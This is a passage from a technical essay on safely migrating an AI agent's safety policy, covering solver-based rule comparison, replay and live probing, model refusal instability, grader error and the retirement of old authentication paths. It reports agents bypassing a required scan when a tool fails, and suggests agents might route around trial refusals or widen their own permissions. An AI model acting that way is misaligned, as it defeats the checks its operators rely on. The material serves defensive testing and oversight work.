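Han distinguishes declared protection, which a configuration specifies, from delivered protection, which a particular client receives when it connects. In the earlier example of a server with two websites, the declared protection for one site was quantum-resistant encryption, but the delivered protection was the older kind.

Losing the protection doesn't cause a visible fault. The server starts, its configuration passes validation, the tests succeed and clients connect. But an attacker can record the traffic now and decrypt it once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. By contrast, when Han asked agents to support older clients, 9 of 20 runs produced an invalid configuration. Typically the agent had added algorithms that the server refused to load, so the server wouldn't start and the first routine check would have exposed the mistake.

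Agents' code can also pass tests and still be insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code met the visible checks but did not achieve the task's security purpose. In 52 of them, the repair introduced a new vulnerability.

To compare ways of catching such losses, Han built sixteen server configurations, of which six lost protection and ten made legitimate changes. Let $c$ be the configuration before a change, $c'$ the configuration afterwards and $R$ a set of test clients. The change counts as a loss if

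$$\exists\, p \in R:\quad \mathit{Protected}(c,p)\ \text{ and }\ \neg\mathit{Protected}(c',p).$$

In other words, at least one client had quantum-resistant encryption before the change and no longer has it. Han compared three kinds of check with this standard:

| What the check examines | Losses caught | A loss it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The main configuration file | 2 of 6 | A second file overrides the main one |
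| The effective configuration, as the server software reports it | 4 of 6 | A change in the order of options moves a client to older encryption |
| A live connection from a standard client | 6 of 6 | None of these six |

None of the checks flagged the ten legitimate changes, but ten constructed examples are too few to estimate the false alarm rate. Han tried to measure that rate on real changes but found only 30 suitable ones, and the study's plan required 100.

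Even the live check's result depended on which client was used. A test client that accepted only quantum-resistant encryption did not detect the change in order, because it could still connect securely while the standard client could not. Han later built a case that the standard client also failed to detect, in which the server withdrew one of two quantum-resistant methods. The newest SSH client stayed protected, but an older version switched to ordinary encryption. Han's survey of thirteen SSH clients showed that no single client could detect the loss of either method.

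Open-source scanners didn't solve the problem. Han ran them on seven configurations that had lost protection, and none of the scores or pass-fail results changed, although some scanners' detailed output identified the lost algorithm. An automated system that reads only the score or pass-fail result would therefore miss the loss.

For an AI safety policy, the declared rule is the one in the current file, and the delivered rule is what happens when a particular user, tool or model attempts the action. The office agent's file may prohibit sending documents outside the company, but its calendar tool may still attach them to an invitation. This example is an analogy to Han's result. One of Han's exploratory tests came closer to an AI permission rule, though it involved no agent or AI policy. It used a system that controls which programs may contact one another. After an access policy was loosened,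 the system stopped refusing three of four kinds of client and produced no error.

The analogy is limited because Han's standard covers one known property, and software can check from a connection whether that property survived. A safety policy contains many rules, and some depend on judgement, such as whether a message is manipulative. A migration may also change a rule on purpose. The operator must therefore decide which protections should remain before a check can detect that one is missing.

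### Attaching the requirement to the action

Ma and colleagues' agents could skip a required scan because the requirement was part of a procedure that they could leave when the scanner failed. Operators can reduce this risk by attaching the requirement to the action it protects. The table shows how this rule applies to the experiments.

| Requirement attached to the procedure | How the agent can lose it | Requirement attached to the action |
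|---|---|---|
| Run the scanner before using the upload tool | The scanner fails and the agent uploads another way | Every upload needs a valid scan of the file's current contents |
| Include a signature check in the release script | The script runs the check but ignores the result | The installer refuses any release without a valid signature |
| Tell the agent not to change certain settings | A request describes the same change in other words | The configuration tool refuses changes to those settings |

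The office agent's instruction to "look up the recipient in the staff directory before using the mail tool" is a procedure, which the agent can avoid by switching to another mail tool. If the mail gateway bans outside addresses, the ban still applies after the switch, but the agent can look for another way to finish the job, such as asking a member of staff to send the file.

During a migration, each approval should also record the policy version, recipient and exact attachment it covers. The gateway should check these again when it sends the message. If version 2 takes effect while a message is waiting, the agent needs a new approval to replace the one from version 1.

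Policy changes also need safeguards. The agent can draft the new file, but a person or separate program should check that the prohibitions meant to survive still work before installing it. Changes that deliberately loosen the policy need explicit approval. These steps slow conversion, particularly when a policy changes often, but they prevent the agent from solving a problem by quietly giving itself more permission.

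The rule applies only to the actions it lists. If an operator protects outgoing email but forgets calendar attachments, an agent can still use the attachments, and an agent with shell access may be able to avoid both tools. If the operator can't place a check on everything the shell can reach, it is safer to remove shell access or run the agent on a machine that holds no sensitive files or credentials.

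## Testing that the new policy holds on every route

Even with a check on each action, an operator still needs to test that every route reaches the check and that the new rules mean what their writers intended. The operator can start by comparing the text of the two policies, then replay past requests, run old and new components together while injecting faults, and probe the live system. Rules trained into a model also need repeated trials.

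Amazon runs automated policy comparison in production, and researchers have measured how models and automated graders vary between versions. The plans below for testing mixed versions and probing from outside are inferred from the failures described in earlier sections. Nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on an AI policy migration.

### Comparing the rules with a solver

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. To compare two policies, an analysis tool turns each one into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy permits. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the sets of requests that the old and new policies permit, the solver looks for a request $r$ such that

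$$r \in P_2 \quad\text{and}\quad r \notin P_1.$$

Any such request is a new permission. Swapping the two policies finds permissions that the migration removes.

AWS designed Cedar, its open-source language for access rules, for this kind of analysis. *Cedar* (2024) explains that the tool turns the solver's answer into a concrete request on which the two policies differ. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a compare command that gives one of four verdicts for each type of user, action and resource: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each policy permits something the other refuses.

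Suppose version 1 of the office agent's policy permits email to anyone but refuses to attach payroll files. Version 2 is meant to keep that ban and add a ban on emailing outside addresses, but it combines them into a single rule that refuses an email if the recipient is outside the company *and* the attachment is a payroll file.

| Recipient | Attachment | Version 1 | Version 2, draft | Version 2, corrected |
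|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Ordinary | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Company | Payroll | Refuses | Permits | Refuses |
| Outside | Ordinary | Permits | Permits | Refuses |
| Outside | Payroll | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The solver finds the request in the second row, a payroll file sent to a colleague, but no request that version 1 permits and the draft refuses. The draft is therefore more permissive than version 1, even though its author meant to tighten the rules. Splitting the prohibition in two makes the draft less permissive than version 1, and the two then differ only on ordinary outside email.

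A careful reader could check four kinds of request by hand, but real policies depend on text, numbers, dates and group membership. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that may grant bulk discounts, except on limited-edition products. An edit narrows that exception to orders of more than 200 units. The new policy then allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy would have blocked, even though the extra condition looks stricter.

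Zelkova does the same for Amazon's cloud access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes a policy that stops students from opening an exam's answer sheet but lets everyone else, including people outside the course, read the whole folder. Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, so an operator can run such a comparison after every edit.

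Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, proved that Cedar's translation into formulas and the step that turns a solver's answer back into a request are both correct. The proofs assume that the solver works. AWS's production service is a separate program, which its developers test daily against the proved version.

The comparison covers every request that the schema allows. A schema declares the users, actions and data that a request can contain. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can also be written as Cedar policies. The company could therefore write the payroll ban once and check each new version against it. It could also check that the interim policy for the overlap permits nothing that version 1 refuses.

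A solver examines only the rules, so it can't find a server that still loads version 1 or a shim that mislabels a request. If the old rules are in another format, somebody has to translate them into Cedar first, and a translation error makes the comparison wrong.

The method also doesn't work on prose. "Don't send anything sensitive" doesn't define which requests it covers, so there is no formula to search. AWS's agent service can use a language model to translate an administrator's prose into Cedar and then check the result for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything. But any comparison then uses the translation, which may differ from what the administrator meant. A model's trained behaviour has no text to translate, and the same request can get different answers on different tries.

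### Replaying recorded requests

In a replay, the operator runs past requests through both policies and records where the results differ, without acting on the new result. AWS offers a live version in Policy, a feature of its AgentCore service that checks each tool call an agent makes against Cedar policies. The feature became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the service can evaluate a trial policy on real traffic while the active policies alone decide each request. It counts the decisions the trial policy would have changed.

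A migration team should count new permissions separately from new refusals, since only the permissions can open a hole in the rules.

Several details can spoil the test. AgentCore has a second setting, also called `LOG_ONLY`, that applies to the whole policy engine, and an administrator who picks it by mistake turns off enforcement of every policy. The service evaluates each trial policy with the active ones but not with other trial policies, so the results don't show how two new policies would behave together. The operator shouldn't count incomplete evaluations as agreement. When recording traffic for replay, the company should save each request before the compatibility shim adds a version label, because otherwise the replay doesn't test the shim.

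Suppose the company replays 30,000 requests and finds no unwanted permission. If the true rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{30{,}000}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{30{,}000} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{30{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000. A million similar requests a month could still result in up to about 100 unwanted permissions.

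The requests may not be independent. If 300 scheduled jobs repeatedly sent the same requests to produce all 30,000, the evidence is closer to that from 300 requests, and the bound rises to about 1%. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which tested agents under pressure to meet a business target. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but the runs came from only 40 scenarios, so the upper limit on its violation rate was 8.81%.

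More importantly, the bound applies only to requests like the recorded ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows formally that a guarantee calibrated on harmless data no longer holds once an adversary changes the inputs. The office agent's worst case is a request to write to an outsider that omits the version field. If no employee has ever sent one, the recording doesn't contain it, and replaying ten times as many requests wouldn't test it.

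A few well-chosen attacks can provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers an attack that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. If the attack fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and half that rate. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning supports testing suspected weak points directly.

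*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing until an upper limit on the chance of seeing a new type of failure drops below a chosen threshold. The method can allow for known differences between the test and real use, but an operator rarely knows in advance how an attacker's requests will differ from the test requests.

### Testing mixed versions and failures

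During the overlap, old and new components run together, and some of the worst failures need a particular combination of them. Suppose the company has three client versions, two file formats and four models. It also wants to test five fault conditions: no fault, a request that the parser can't read, an unreachable policy store, a staff directory that times out, and an error from the main model. That gives

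$$3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 5 = 120 \text{ cases.}$$

The company can cut this number by identifying which components can affect each result. For example, the newest client might reject the old file format, and the mail gateway might check every message the same way, whichever model wrote it.

| What the company tests | How | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The newest client with the old format | Confirm once that the client refuses | 1 |
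| The five other pairs of client and format, under each fault | Replace the models with a script that always attempts the prohibited action | 25 |
| The models' own behaviour | Call all four directly, then reach the three backups through the fallback chain | 7 |

This leaves 33 cases. The script makes the second group smaller and also more informative, because a cautious model might never attempt the prohibited action, which would leave the gateway untested.

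Each case needs three requests: one that both versions prohibit, one that only version 2 prohibits, and one that both permit. Without the permitted request, a broken test machine that refuses everything would appear to pass.

The smaller plan could miss failures if its assumptions are wrong. For example, an older model with its own connection to the mail server would bypass the gateway, and the script wouldn't detect it. The company should therefore run a random sample of the omitted cases with real models.

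If the company can't justify those assumptions, it can instead test every *pair* of conditions. Twenty cases are enough if it numbers the faults $i$ from 0 to 4 and the models $j$ from 0 to 3, then tests each combination of fault and model once, using client $(i+j) \bmod 3$ and format $(i+j) \bmod 2$. These cases expose any failure that depends on just two of the four factors and happens every time. They can miss a failure that requires the oldest client, the old format and a policy-store outage together, because 20 cases can't include all 30 combinations of client, format and fault. The company should add the combinations ranked most dangerous in its route inventory.

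Neither plan covers a fault that nobody listed, or two faults at once.

### Probing the live system and logging the deciding version

A test environment may not match the servers that handle real requests. Probing the live system tests the protection those servers actually provide. In Han's encryption experiment, it was the only one of three checks that caught every loss of protection.

For the office agent, a tester could use an account with ordinary employee rights and try to send a blank document to an outside mailbox that the company owns. They would then repeat this through every known address, with each client version, and with the version field missing. If one of a hundred servers is out of date, the tester needs 299 independent, randomly routed tries for a 95% chance of reaching it. Contacting each server directly is much quicker, if the network allows it.

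A refusal doesn't prove that version 2 works, because a spam filter might have stopped the message. To find out, the company needs a log entry for every decision containing:

- the policy version, and a fingerprint calculated from the rules in the engine's memory
- the reason the engine chose that version, such as a missing field or a failed parse
- the server, address and client version that handled the request
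- the model that proposed the action
- the result

The fingerprint matters because two servers can report the same version number after loading different rules. The engine should also determine the version itself, because if it copies the version from the request, the log will contain only what the sender claimed.

The tester then matches probes to log entries. A refused probe should have an entry that names version 2. If a probe has no entry, it took a route that doesn't log its decisions, or something stopped it before it reached the engine. The company can also check ordinary traffic by comparing the mail server's outgoing messages with the engine's permissions. Any message without a matching permission left by another route.

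Testers should call forbidden tools directly by name, as well as asking the agent to misbehave. AgentCore, for example, hides tools from an agent if the policy would always refuse them. If the agent never tries to call a hidden tool, the test hasn't checked whether the gateway would block the call.

### Testing what a model has learned

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testing a trained rule requires repeated trials. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. An automated grader classed each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different verdicts across the 20 runs. Some variation remained at a temperature of zero, partly because the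 grader was inconsistent.

Larsen recommends one run per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at a low temperature, and ten when combining results from several temperatures. These runs are meant to find the model's usual verdict, but an attacker needs only one unusual answer. A model that complies with a request 5% of the time has a 60% chance of refusing it ten times in a row. At that rate, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It makes sense to use most of those runs on borderline requests. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm.

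Grading this many responses usually requires an automated grader, which makes its own mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with human labels on responses to jailbreak attacks and plain harmful requests. One grader had flagged all 6,642 responses as harmful, but people judged only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced set of these responses, four other graders did little better than chance on average. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the study provides much more evidence about false alarms than about harmful responses that the first grader missed.

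A new model's writing style can also affect its score. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. A grader may also not apply the new policy at all. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they were unlikely to change their judgments when given a definition of safety that differed from their own.

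If people label a sample of the responses, the operator can correct for a grader's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that also works for violations. Let $\hat p$ be the share of responses that the grader flags, $q_1$ the share of real violations it catches and $q_0$ the share of acceptable responses it clears. The corrected violation rate is

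$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the grader clears 98% of acceptable responses from both models, but catches 80% of the old model's violations and only 56% of the new model's, the same size gap that Eiras and colleagues found. If it flags 5% of the old model's responses and 4.5% of the new model's, the new model seems slightly safer. Correcting for the grader's errors gives violation rates of 3.8% for the old model and 4.6% for the new one, so the new model is less safe. The operator therefore needs a labelled sample from each model, and a small sample leaves too much uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 labels to narrow the range to ten percentage points, which is still far too wide for this comparison.

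A regression is a request that the old model handled safely and the new one doesn't, so finding one requires testing both models. Li and colleagues ran nine pairs of older and newer models through the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. It rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok. Only these two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain. Four models graded the runs and usually agreed, but no person checked the grades.

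*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) collected more than 82,000 human ratings of responses to a fixed set of 726 adversarial prompts. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against their predecessors, and slightly less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

An operator should also test every version that remains reachable, not just the oldest and newest. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between how often models' code works and how often it is secure. In three model families, the gap widened in the middle versions before narrowing, and comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the widening.

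Rolling back to the old model also needs its own test. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that reverting to an older model could lose more abilities than upgrading did. That study was about judging search results, so applying it to safety is an inference. Still, a company that plans to roll back in an emergency should know what the older model will permit.

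### A release checklist

Test results go out of date when the system changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. A change to one component then invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions, but it suits a migration because components change one at a time. The last column of the table below applies the idea to the office agent.

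| Item | Evidence required before release | Repeat after a change to |
|---|---|---|
| The new rules permit only what the company intended | The solver's verdict for each action, with a named person's approval of every new permission | The rules or the schema |
| Rules that a solver can't read | A reviewer's list of old prohibitions, each with a test request and its result | The prose or the model |
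| Ordinary work continues | Replay results in both directions, the number of independent sources, and the number of incomplete evaluations | The rules or normal traffic |
| Mixed versions stay safe | The expected result for all three requests in each of the 33 cases, plus a random sample of the omitted ones | Any client, format, model or fallback setting |
| Live routes apply version 2 | Refused probes from every address and server, each with a matching log entry | The network, servers or gateway |
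| No action bypasses the engine | A comparison of outgoing messages with logged permissions that leaves none unexplained | Any tool or its credentials |
| Every reachable model is strict enough | Repeated trials, human labels for each model, and a list of requests that only the new model permits | A model, filter, prompt or grader |
| Rollback is safe | The same probes and model tests, run on the configuration the company would restore | Either version |

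An item without evidence should count as open, even if the company has no reason to expect a problem. If the company has to release anyway, it can disable the affected action until the test is complete. For example, the office agent could keep reading documents and arranging meetings while its email tool stays off.

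## Retiring the old rules

A release can pass every item on that checklist while the old rules still decide some callers' requests. Removing those rules can take years, as happened with an old sign-in method at Microsoft, a service that issues credentials on AWS servers, and Azure AD Graph, an interface to Microsoft's directory of users. Attackers used the sign-in method constantly, an intruder exploited the AWS service before its replacement existed, and a researcher demonstrated the Azure AD Graph flaw only in test accounts. None of these systems enforced an AI safety policy, so applying their history to AI safety policies is an inference.

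### Sign-in without a second factor

With basic authentication, a mail program sends the user's name and password with every request. Microsoft's replacement gives the program a token that expires and works only for a particular application. It also lets a company require multi-factor authentication (MFA), such as a code from a phone as well as the password. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2022) warned that basic authentication doesn't support MFA. Even if a company required MFA from its staff, an attacker could therefore sign in with only a guessed password through an older mail protocol such as IMAP. As with the office agent's shim, the caller could avoid the newer rule by choosing the older format.

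The old method, basic authentication, survived because most servers enabled it by default and much software relied on it. In mid-2019, Microsoft's mail service received about 70 million connections a day that used it, according to Practical 365's *Four-Year Campaign to Eradicate Basic Authentication*.

*Why Basic Authentication for Exchange Online is So Bad* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2020) cites Microsoft figures showing that attackers broke into about 1.2 million accounts in January 2020, or 0.5% of the total. They got into 480,000 of those by password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), and 99% of the spraying used basic authentication. Microsoft (2022) later reported that customers who had disabled basic authentication suffered 67% fewer compromises than those who still used it. Companies that disabled it early were probably more careful in other ways too, so disabling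 it may not account for the whole difference.

Microsoft announced the shutdown of Basic authentication in 2019 and postponed it in February 2021 for protocols that customers were still using. Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021) set a new date of October 1, 2022. The company then switched the method off for randomly chosen customers and allowed each one reprieve per protocol, until the end of 2022. By July 2023, daily connections using Basic authentication had fallen almost to zero. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* states that even the company's support staff cannot turn it back on. Attackers still try the closed protocols, but their attempts fail immediately.

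Microsoft left basic authentication in place for one protocol, SMTP AUTH, which applications and office devices use to send mail. It was among the protocols that password sprayers favoured. Microsoft had planned to end basic authentication for SMTP AUTH in September 2025. Under its *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026), it will instead be off by default from the end of December 2026, but administrators will be able to turn it back on. Microsoft will announce a final removal date in the second half of 2027, eight years after the campaign began.

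### AWS's first metadata service

A program running on a rented AWS server can query a local service for information about that server, including temporary credentials for the customer's other AWS resources. Version 1 of the service responds to any simple request, so if a website on the server has a flaw that lets outsiders relay requests through it, they can collect the credentials. Version 2, which AWS launched in November 2019, requires the caller to obtain a session token first, and most such flaws don't let outsiders do that.

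The best-known theft came earlier that year. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, an intruder relayed requests through a firewall at the bank Capital One, obtained credentials from the metadata service and copied more than 100 million credit applications. The firewall also had far more permissions than it needed. Fortune (2020) reported that the breach exposed about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, and that a regulator fined the bank $80 million. Amazon told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that the metadata service hadn't caused the breach in any way and blamed the firewall's configuration. Version 2 didn't exist yet, so the case shows how much harm the old path could allow but doesn't show what happened once AWS offered a better one alongside it.

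Surveys by the monitoring company Datadog indicate roughly the exposure since then by showing how many AWS servers required version 2, so that version 1 no longer worked.

| Date | Servers requiring version 2 |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | About 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | About half |

The figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 come from Datadog Security Labs, and the most recent one comes from *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). An attacker can steal from a server that still accepts version 1 only if something running on it also has a flaw.

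Version 1 lasted because old software would have failed without it and because customers had to remove it themselves. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that customers historically had to enforce version 2 on each server by hand. AWS gave them little reason to hurry. It still called both versions "fully secure" in *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), though it recommended moving to version 2. The same announcement made version 2 the default for new server types from mid-2024, but customers can still turn version 1 on.

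Closing version 1 also has limits. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes malware that spreads through software packages and collects credentials from the metadata service. Version 2 does little to stop this malware, because code already running on the server can request a token like any other program.

### The Azure AD Graph flaw

Programs use Azure AD Graph to read and change a company's directory of users, groups and permissions. Microsoft replaced it with Microsoft Graph and gave customers three years' notice, which ran out in mid-2023. Too much software still depended on the old interface, so Microsoft kept postponing the deadlines. Kristopher Bash (2024), writing for Microsoft, announced a two-month delay to the first stage of the shutdown. In January 2025 Microsoft set the complete shutdown for July 1. Four days before that date, Bash (2025) announced in *Important Update*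 that it would move to early September.

On July 14 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw in the interface, and Microsoft later listed the flaw as CVE-2025-55241. Some of Microsoft's services use internal tokens to act on behalf of a user, and the old interface didn't properly check which customer each token came from. Mollema's account, *One Token to rule them all* (2025), explains that someone with a token from their own test organisation could have acted as an administrator at almost any other organisation using the service.

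These tokens bypassed customers' sign-in rules, so customers couldn't have protected themselves. They also couldn't have noticed an intruder reading their directory, because the old interface lacked the request logs that its successor has. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records.

Microsoft corrected the check worldwide within three days of the report, and in August it restricted who could obtain such tokens for the old interface. The repair closed this hole while the interface was still running. If Microsoft had kept to its July 1 retirement date, the interface would have stopped working thirteen days before Mollema reported the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that the company's public notice told customers they didn't need to do anything, which gave them no new reason to migrate. In June 2026 Microsoft still described the interface as in "a phased retirement cycle".

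### Finding out who still uses the old path

AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* describes a procedure that would suit many migrations. Each server counts its calls to version 1, and a free tool identifies the programs that make them. The customer updates those programs until the count reaches zero and then requires version 2. After that, a different counter records the calls the server refuses, so the customer can check whether a program that has just broken was still using version 1. AWS (2024) announced that counter more than four years after launching version 2.

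Recent traffic doesn't show every program that still depends on the old system. The lists that Microsoft emailed to Azure AD Graph customers covered only the previous 28 days, so they could miss a program that runs once a quarter. Microsoft also recommends searching source code for the old address and checking which applications have permission to use it. These checks find seasonal programs, but they also turn up permissions that nobody uses, so the operator needs the traffic records as well.

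For the office agent, the company would list every tool that appears in the log under version 1, every configuration file that contains the old address and every credential that the old endpoint accepts, then name a person responsible for each. Bash suggests separating a company's own applications from those it gets from suppliers, because the company can rewrite its own but may have to wait for a supplier's new release.

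The list shouldn't grow while people work through it. Microsoft refused new applications access to Azure AD Graph five months before it restricted existing ones. The company that runs the office agent could likewise reject version 1 requests from any tool that isn't already on its list.

### Announcing the date

Two standard HTTP headers let a server include the dates in its replies. RFC 9745 defines `Deprecation`, which gives the time from which developers should stop relying on an address, and RFC 8594 defines `Sunset`, which gives the time when the address is likely to stop responding. If the company deprecates the office agent's old endpoint on February 1, 2027 and plans to close it on May 1, each reply would include:

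```
Deprecation: @1801440000
Sunset: Sat, 01 May 2027 00:00:00 GMT
```

The number in the first line is in seconds since the start of 1970. The sunset date can't be earlier than the deprecation date, and a server can add a link to migration instructions. Both headers are only hints, so the old endpoint works as before until somebody closes it, and a program that ignores unfamiliar headers will never report them. A shared gateway can record every reply that contains a `Sunset` header and tell the owner of the tool that received it.

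Many people also miss the announcements meant for them. Practical 365 reports that only half of Microsoft's large customers read posts in its message centre, and fewer of the small ones did. Administrators were far more likely to read a notice on the service faults page, presumably because they were already looking there for the cause of a problem.

### Refusing old traffic for short periods

Switching off the old rules for a short, planned period reveals systems that still depend on them and that announcements missed. Microsoft switched off protocols for 48 hours for some small customers, whose administrators could turn them back on if something broke. Its plans for 2022 included test shutoffs of 12 to 48 hours for customers still using basic authentication, and in 2025 it planned one or two test shutoffs of 8 to 24 hours for Azure AD Graph.

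Even a well-run campaign to retire an old protocol can hurt someone. One ambulance service relied on email for its instructions to collect patients. When Microsoft disabled the protocol, the ambulances got no messages until administrators found the cause and restored the protocol. Before the first trial, an operator should therefore identify which dependants can't tolerate an interruption, and test those separately with somebody watching.

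The company could first refuse version 1 for an hour on a quiet morning, then for a full day, and then for a period that includes the end of a month, when payroll runs. The error message should name the rule and its replacement so that whoever reads it knows what to change.

Trials need extra care when the caller is an AI agent. Ma and colleagues found that agents sometimes drop a safeguard when a tool fails, so an agent might treat a trial refusal as another tool failure and try to work around it. This is an inference, since nobody appears to have run such a trial on an agent. During each trial, the operator should watch the other routes in the inventory and investigate any job that succeeds unexpectedly.

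### Switching the default, then deleting

After the trials, the operator refuses old requests by default and permits only named exceptions. This default protects people who never change it, but anyone with enough access can reverse it. AWS therefore advises customers to remove the permission to undo the enforcement setting.

The setting's name can mislead, because enforcing version 2 across an account doesn't change servers that already accept version 1. AWS refuses to launch servers that accept version 1 and prevents anyone from enabling it on servers that have it off, but an account with enforcement on can still contain hundreds of servers with the old path open.

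Deletion removes that uncertainty. For the office agent, this means deleting the version 1 rules, the shim, the old parser and the old endpoint. It also means deleting passwords and tokens issued for the old endpoint, because they may work elsewhere. AWS customers can also set a rule that refuses calls made with credentials from version 1 of the metadata service. A forgotten server can then still hand out credentials, but a thief can't use them for the calls the rule covers. A policy engine could similarly refuse approvals that version 1 granted.

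### How long the old rules should last

Operators disagree about how long to keep an old path, and both sides have good evidence. MCP's rules provide for a long period. Before July 2026, the protocol had no formal process for removing features. A public registry now tracks deprecated features, and the earliest removal date for the current group is July 28, 2027 (Jaiswal, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*).

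A year's notice suits a protocol whose users don't know one another. Every annual job runs at least once in that time, so its owner has a chance to see a warning. A small supplier can plan the work instead of dropping other work to do it. Haste can also weaken security, as may have happened to Gmail's encrypted mail during the move away from SSL 3.0. For an organisation like the ambulance service, a sudden refusal may be more dangerous than the attack it prevents.

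The argument for a short period is that every extra day helps attackers, while many dependants don't use the time to migrate. Microsoft's *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022) acknowledged that some customers still didn't know about the change after nearly three years of notices, trials and press coverage. Applications still depended on Azure AD Graph when its three-year notice expired. Old code may also be getting riskier to keep. Datadog found that the median number of serious known vulnerabilities in a cloud service rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November, and it attributes the rise to AI models that are good at finding them.

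The number of remaining dependants can help decide whether to grant an extension. If it falls every month, more time is reducing the eventual disruption. If it has been level since spring, an extension mostly prolongs the exposure, and another trial refusal is likely to achieve more.

Cisco's DefenseClaw software, which applies guardrails to AI agents, normally gives users at least one release with a warning before a breaking change, but Cisco's *Breaking changes* exempts changes that are critical to security. When Cisco renamed the headers that its plugin sends, version 7.0 accepted both sets of names and warned about the old ones, while version 7.1 drops them. Cisco also promises on that page that breaking changes come only in major versions, so an operator who reads only the notes for 7.0 and 8.0 could miss the removal in 7.1.

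The page doesn't define "security-critical", and an operator would benefit from defining it before disputes arise. One workable test is whether an attacker can reach the old version and whether that version permits an action that the new one prohibits. The office agent's ban on outside email meets that test, but the new version field doesn't.

The company can therefore accept the old format for a year but apply the new rules to it from the first day. The shim would translate an unversioned request and pass it to version 2, which refuses an outside recipient as usual. Old tools can keep doing legitimate work, and an attacker gains nothing by leaving out the version field. This approach fails if version 2 needs information that old requests don't contain, such as the sender's department. The engine then has to look it up or refuse the request.

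MCP's twelve-month period doesn't prevent any of this, because it only limits how soon the project can remove a feature from the specification. An operator can turn off a deprecated feature on its own server at any time.

### Undoing a bad release

Suppose version 2 of the office agent's policy goes live and the accounts team can no longer email suppliers. The company wants version 1 back within minutes. An attacker would also like version 1 back, and might try to put the old policy file on the server. A signature check alone can't stop this, because the company signed version 1.

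The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing software updates safely, addresses the problem with numbers and expiry dates inside the signed data. Adapted to a policy engine, the rule is simple. Let $N$ be the highest number the engine has accepted so far. At time $t$, it accepts a new file with number $n$ and expiry time $e$ only if the signature is valid and

$$n > N \quad\text{and}\quad t < e.$$

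It then sets $N$ to $n$. To go back, the company signs the old rules again under a new number:

| File number | Rules in the file | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Version 1 | Applies them before the migration |
| 42 | Version 2 | Accepts the file |
| 41, from an attacker | Version 1 | Refuses, because 41 is lower than 42 |
| 43 | Version 1, signed again | Accepts the file |
| 44 | Version 2 with suppliers allowed | Accepts the file and will refuse 43 from now on |

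Files 41 and 43 contain the same rules, but only someone with the signing key can produce file 43. The company can therefore decide to return to version 1, but an attacker cannot force that return with an old copy.

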